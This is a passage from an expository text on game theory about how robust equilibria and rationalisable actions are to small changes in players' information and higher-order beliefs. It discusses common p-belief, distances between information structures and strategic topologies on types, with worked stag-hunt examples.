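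It is also unknown whether the two strict definitions still agree when there are more than two actions. Morris and colleagues show that they do if the nearby games must also be supermodular.

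## How close must information be for every equilibrium to survive?

A robust equilibrium survives every small change in what the players know, and many strict equilibria are not robust. We can also ask which changes are small enough for every strict equilibrium to survive. Monderer and Samet answered in 1989 that, with high probability, it must be common p-belief, for p close to 1, that payoffs are those of the original game.

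This works because every strict equilibrium is p-dominant for some thresholds below 1. In the stag hunt, hunting stag has a threshold of 3/4 for each hunter. If there is a 0.99 probability that the hunters have common 0.75-belief that both have the usual payoffs, there is an equilibrium in which both hunt stag at least 99% of the time. Other strict equilibria have thresholds closer to 1, so p must be close to 1 to protect them all. Oyama notes that the result doesn't need a common prior, since it assumes common belief instead of deriving it.

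The condition is also necessary. Suppose that, for some p, common p-belief in the original payoffs has probability 0.9. Take a game in which each player chooses 1 only if they believe with probability at least p that all the others will, and let types whose payoffs differ from the original ones always choose 0. In any equilibrium, the event that everyone chooses 1 is p-evident, so its probability is at most 0.9.

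### Distances between information structures

An analyst's model may include uncertainty and still be slightly wrong about what the players know. An *information structure* consists of a prior and a description of which states each player can tell apart. We want a measure of distance between information structures such that when two are close, every equilibrium of every game with one structure has a counterpart with nearly the same payoffs in the same game with the other.

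For a single decision-maker, it is enough that the person's own information hardly changes. Monderer and Samet (1996) point out in *Proximity of Information in Games with Incomplete Information* that this isn't enough for a group. The earlier stag hunt with numbered states shows why. Hunter 2 is committed to hare in state 0, which has probability 0.01, and this makes both hunters hunt hare in every state. The doubt spreads because hunter 1 can't tell state 0 from state 1, hunter 2 can't tell state 1 from state 2, and so on.

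Suppose that hunter 1 learns to tell state 0 from state 1. Both hunters have the same information as before in all the other states, which have a total probability of 0.98. But when the state is 1, hunter 1 can now rule out state 0, so there is an equilibrium in which both hunt stag in every state except 0. This raises the probability that both hunt stag from 0 to 0.99.

Monderer and Samet keep the states and the prior fixed and describe each player's information as a partition, which divides the states into cells that the player can't see inside. At a given state, a player's old and new cells are within δ of each other if each has at most a share δ of its probability outside the other. The distance between two structures is the smallest δ for which, with probability at least 1 − δ, two things are true:

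- every player's old and new cells are within δ of each other;
- this fact is common (1 − δ)-belief.

Both must hold whether we use the old partitions or the new ones to work out the players' beliefs.

In the example, the two structures have identical cells from state 2 upwards. But at the cell {1, 2}, hunter 2 gives these states a probability of only 0.4975, and the resulting doubt carries over to the higher states. The distance between the structures is just over ½, and it stays above ½ however unlikely we make state 0. Monderer and Samet show that this is the least demanding kind of closeness that gives the continuity we want.

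Kajii and Morris (1998), in *Payoff continuity in incomplete information games*, keep the types fixed and change the prior. They prove that two priors are close in the required sense if and only if

1. they give every event a similar probability;
2. with high probability, it is common p-belief, for p close to 1, that each type's conditional beliefs are similar under both priors.

The first condition isn't enough by itself. Suppose we keep the hunters' original information but move the 0.01 of probability from state 0 to state 1. No event's probability changes by more than 0.01, but hunter 2 is now never committed to hare, so both hunters always hunting stag is an equilibrium.

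### Why the equilibria must be approximate

Both distances compare equilibria under one information structure with approximate equilibria under the other. In an approximate equilibrium, players can gain at most a small amount by switching strategies. The comparison allows these small gains because even a tiny change in information can eliminate an exact equilibrium. For example, suppose player 1 can bet on rain, winning 1 if it rains and losing 1 if not, and player 2 receives 10 whenever player 1 bets. If the probability of rain is exactly ½, player 1 is indifferent, so there is an equilibrium in which player 1 bets and player 2 receives 10. If the probability is 0.499, player 1 never bets in equilibrium, and player 2 gets nothing. Betting is still an approximate equilibrium, because player 1's expected loss from it is only 0.002.

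We could design a similar game around any other probability. *Payoff Continuity in Games of Incomplete Information Across Models of Knowledge* (Kambhampati, 2025) cites a general theorem of this kind, proved by Gensbittel, Peski and Renault in 2022. If we insist on exact equilibria, the only notion of closeness that works is the trivial one, in which no structure is close to any other.

The definition of approximate equilibrium must not be too loose either. *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* (Bergemann, Morris and Veiel, 2024) requires the possible gain from switching actions to be small for almost every type, and notes that limiting the average gain would be a much weaker condition. In the original numbered states, suppose both hunters hunt stag, except for hunter 2 in state 0. Only hunter 1's type {0, 1} would gain by switching. It would gain about 1, but its prior probability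 is only 0.02, so the average gain is about 0.02. If only the average gain had to be small, these strategies would count as an approximate equilibrium, and the contagion would seem harmless.

### How the two distances are related

Kajii and Morris could not compare their distance directly with Monderer and Samet's. When only the prior changes, each type keeps its name, so we know which old type corresponds to which new one, but we have to work this out when the partitions change. Kajii and Morris conjectured that two structures are close in Monderer and Samet's sense exactly when we can label the types so that the structures are close in Kajii and Morris's sense.

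Kambhampati proves the conjecture by constructing the labels. Each cell of a player's old partition gets its own label. An old and a new cell nearly coincide if less than half of each cell's probability lies outside the other. At any state where this holds for every player, each player's new cell takes the old cell's label. The remaining new cells get labels that the old partition didn't use. A cell can share more than half of its probability with only one cell of the other partition, so no cell gets two labels and no two cells of the same partition share one.

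The construction has to meet Kambhampati's common support condition, which requires the old and new labels to agree at every state where all the players' cells nearly coincide. Suppose the weather is wet with probability 0.01 and dry otherwise. At first, player 1 can't tell which and has a single type, labelled H. Later, player 1 can tell and has two types. If we label the dry-weather type H and the wet-weather type L, no event's probability changes by more than 0.01. Swapping these two labels leaves player 1's information the same but makes the old and new priors disagree almost completely, because dry weather used to come with H and now comes with L.

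If the partitions are at most ε apart, where ε is below ½, the labels can be chosen so that the priors are also at most ε apart. Conversely, if some choice of labels puts the priors at most such an ε apart, the partitions are at most (N + 1)ε apart, where N is the number of players. The extra Nε allows for states where some player's old and new labels differ.

The equivalence is stronger than it may look. Monderer and Samet's result controls the expected size of the change in payoffs, while Kajii and Morris's controls only the change in expected payoffs, where gains in some states can cancel losses in others. But Kajii and Morris let payoffs depend on the players' types as well as on the state.

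### When payoffs depend only on the facts

Both approaches let a game's payoffs depend on anything the players can jointly tell apart. For instance, a hunter could dislike venison only after receiving exactly 20 messages. Bergemann and colleagues instead let payoffs depend only on a fixed, finite list of facts. They describe an information structure by the probabilities it gives to these facts and to the players' belief hierarchies.

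Two information structures are close if, under each, the players are very likely to have common p-belief, for p near 1, that their belief hierarchies are close to ones that can occur under both. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, when a mediator may correlate the players' actions without changing their beliefs, this is again the least demanding notion of closeness that makes equilibrium outcomes continuous.

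To prove that this closeness is necessary, Bergemann and colleagues need a game for any two information structures that aren't close, with an equilibrium under one that doesn't survive under the other. Earlier proofs committed a few types to an action, which then spread to other types. Here, two types that face the same facts must have the same payoffs, even if their higher-order beliefs differ. They therefore design a game that first rewards players for accurately reporting their beliefs up to some finite order. Players who report particular beliefs then have a dominant action, which spreads to other types as in the email game.

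If the players' types are independent, perfectly correlated, or drawn from a fixed finite set, common belief adds no requirement beyond the ordinary one that the probability distributions be similar.

Bergemann and colleagues also show that every structure has *simple* structures arbitrarily close to it. In a simple structure, each player has finitely many types, each with a different first-order belief. A designer of the players' information can therefore usually consider only simple structures, even when planning for the worst equilibrium.

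### One type at a time

Distances based on prior probabilities don't account for what very rare types do, but an analyst may want to predict the choice of one player with particular beliefs. An action is *rationalisable* for a type if it survives the repeated removal of actions that are never best responses, given the type's beliefs. Chen, Di Tillio and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing the Strategic Impact of Misspecified Beliefs*, use rationalisability because it suits an analyst who doesn't know the true type space. An action is rationalisable for a type exactly when some type with the same hierarchy of beliefs could play it in an equilibrium of some type space.

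Weinstein and Yildiz proved in 2007 that predictions about a player's action can depend on beliefs of arbitrarily high order. Their result assumes that, for each action, some conceivable payoff function would make it dominant. Then for any type, any of its rationalisable actions, and any finite number of orders of belief, there is another type that has almost the same beliefs up to that order but for which that action is the only rationalisable one.

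When the stag hunt's payoffs are common knowledge, both stag and hare are rationalisable. The two chains of states below use the hunters' original information, and each makes one of these actions spread.

| | Chain for hare | Chain for stag |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter 2 in state 0 | always hunts hare | always hunts stag |
| Each state's probability, relative to the one before | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| Belief in the lower of two possible states | 0.5025 | 0.8 |
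| Belief needed for the action to spread | above 0.25 | above 0.75 |
| Only rationalisable action in state 100 | hare | stag |
| Prior probability of state 100 or higher | 0.37 | 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ |

In state 100 of either chain, both hunters know that the payoffs are the usual ones, know that both know it, and so on for 99 orders. Knowing all this about the hunters is still not enough to predict which animal they will hunt.

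The general proof uses the same idea. A rationalisable action is a best response to some belief about the others' actions, which are best responses to further beliefs, and so on. We can follow this chain of justifications for as many orders as we like, then end it with types that have a dominant action. Small adjustments to beliefs about payoffs break any ties.

Weinstein and Yildiz's result is compatible with hare being the robust equilibrium, because the types for which stag spreads this far have almost no prior probability.

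### Which mistakes about beliefs matter?

In *Topologies on Types*, Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris defined a sequence of types as approaching a given type *strategically* if, in every finite game, the actions rationalisable for the given type are exactly those that become approximately rationalisable along the sequence. Chen and colleagues asked what this requires of the types' beliefs.

The clearest answer is for the stricter case in which behaviour must converge at the same rate in all games with bounded payoffs. This happens if and only if beliefs converge at the same rate at every order. The chain for hare fails this condition. Moving from state 100 to state 1,000 makes beliefs match common knowledge for another 900 orders, but the gap at the first order where they don't match is still about one half.

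Chen and colleagues measure the gap between beliefs with the Prohorov distance. Two beliefs are within δ if the probability that one gives to any event is at most δ more than the probability that the other gives to the event widened to include everything within δ of it. The choice of distance matters because some other measures give the same convergence at each separate order but different convergence at all orders together.

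If convergence may be slower in some games than in others, a weaker condition is enough. In a finite game, players can respond to only finitely many distinctions between types. Chen and colleagues therefore define a *frame*, which divides each player's possible types into finitely many groups, such that a player's beliefs about the facts and the other player's group determine the player's own group. Types converge strategically if and only if, for every frame, beliefs about the events in that frame converge at the same rate at every order.

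Chen and colleagues prove two necessary conditions for types to approach the type in the analyst's model strategically. If an event is common p-belief for the model's type, then for the approaching types it must become common belief, at thresholds approaching p, that the players' beliefs up to any given order are close to those in the event. If an event isn't common p-belief for the model's type, this must not happen. To their surprise, they found that these conditions aren't always sufficient.

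The conditions are sufficient when the type in the model belongs to a finite type space, as it does when payoffs are common knowledge. When payoffs are common knowledge in the model, being within δ at every order amounts to common (1 − δ)-belief in those payoffs, so the condition for a single type matches the one Monderer and Samet found for strict equilibria. Bergemann and colleagues connect the two views more generally by showing that two information structures are close in their sense if and only if, with high prior probability, the players' hierarchies are close in the strategic sense.

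Lipman's result about common priors and finite orders of belief doesn't carry over to closeness in this sense. Dekel and colleagues found that finite types can approximate every type strategically, but not if they must have a common prior. Chen and colleagues go further and show that, arbitrarily close to any type, there is a neighbourhood of types that fit no common prior. In some games, every sufficiently accurate model of players with such beliefs lacks a common prior.
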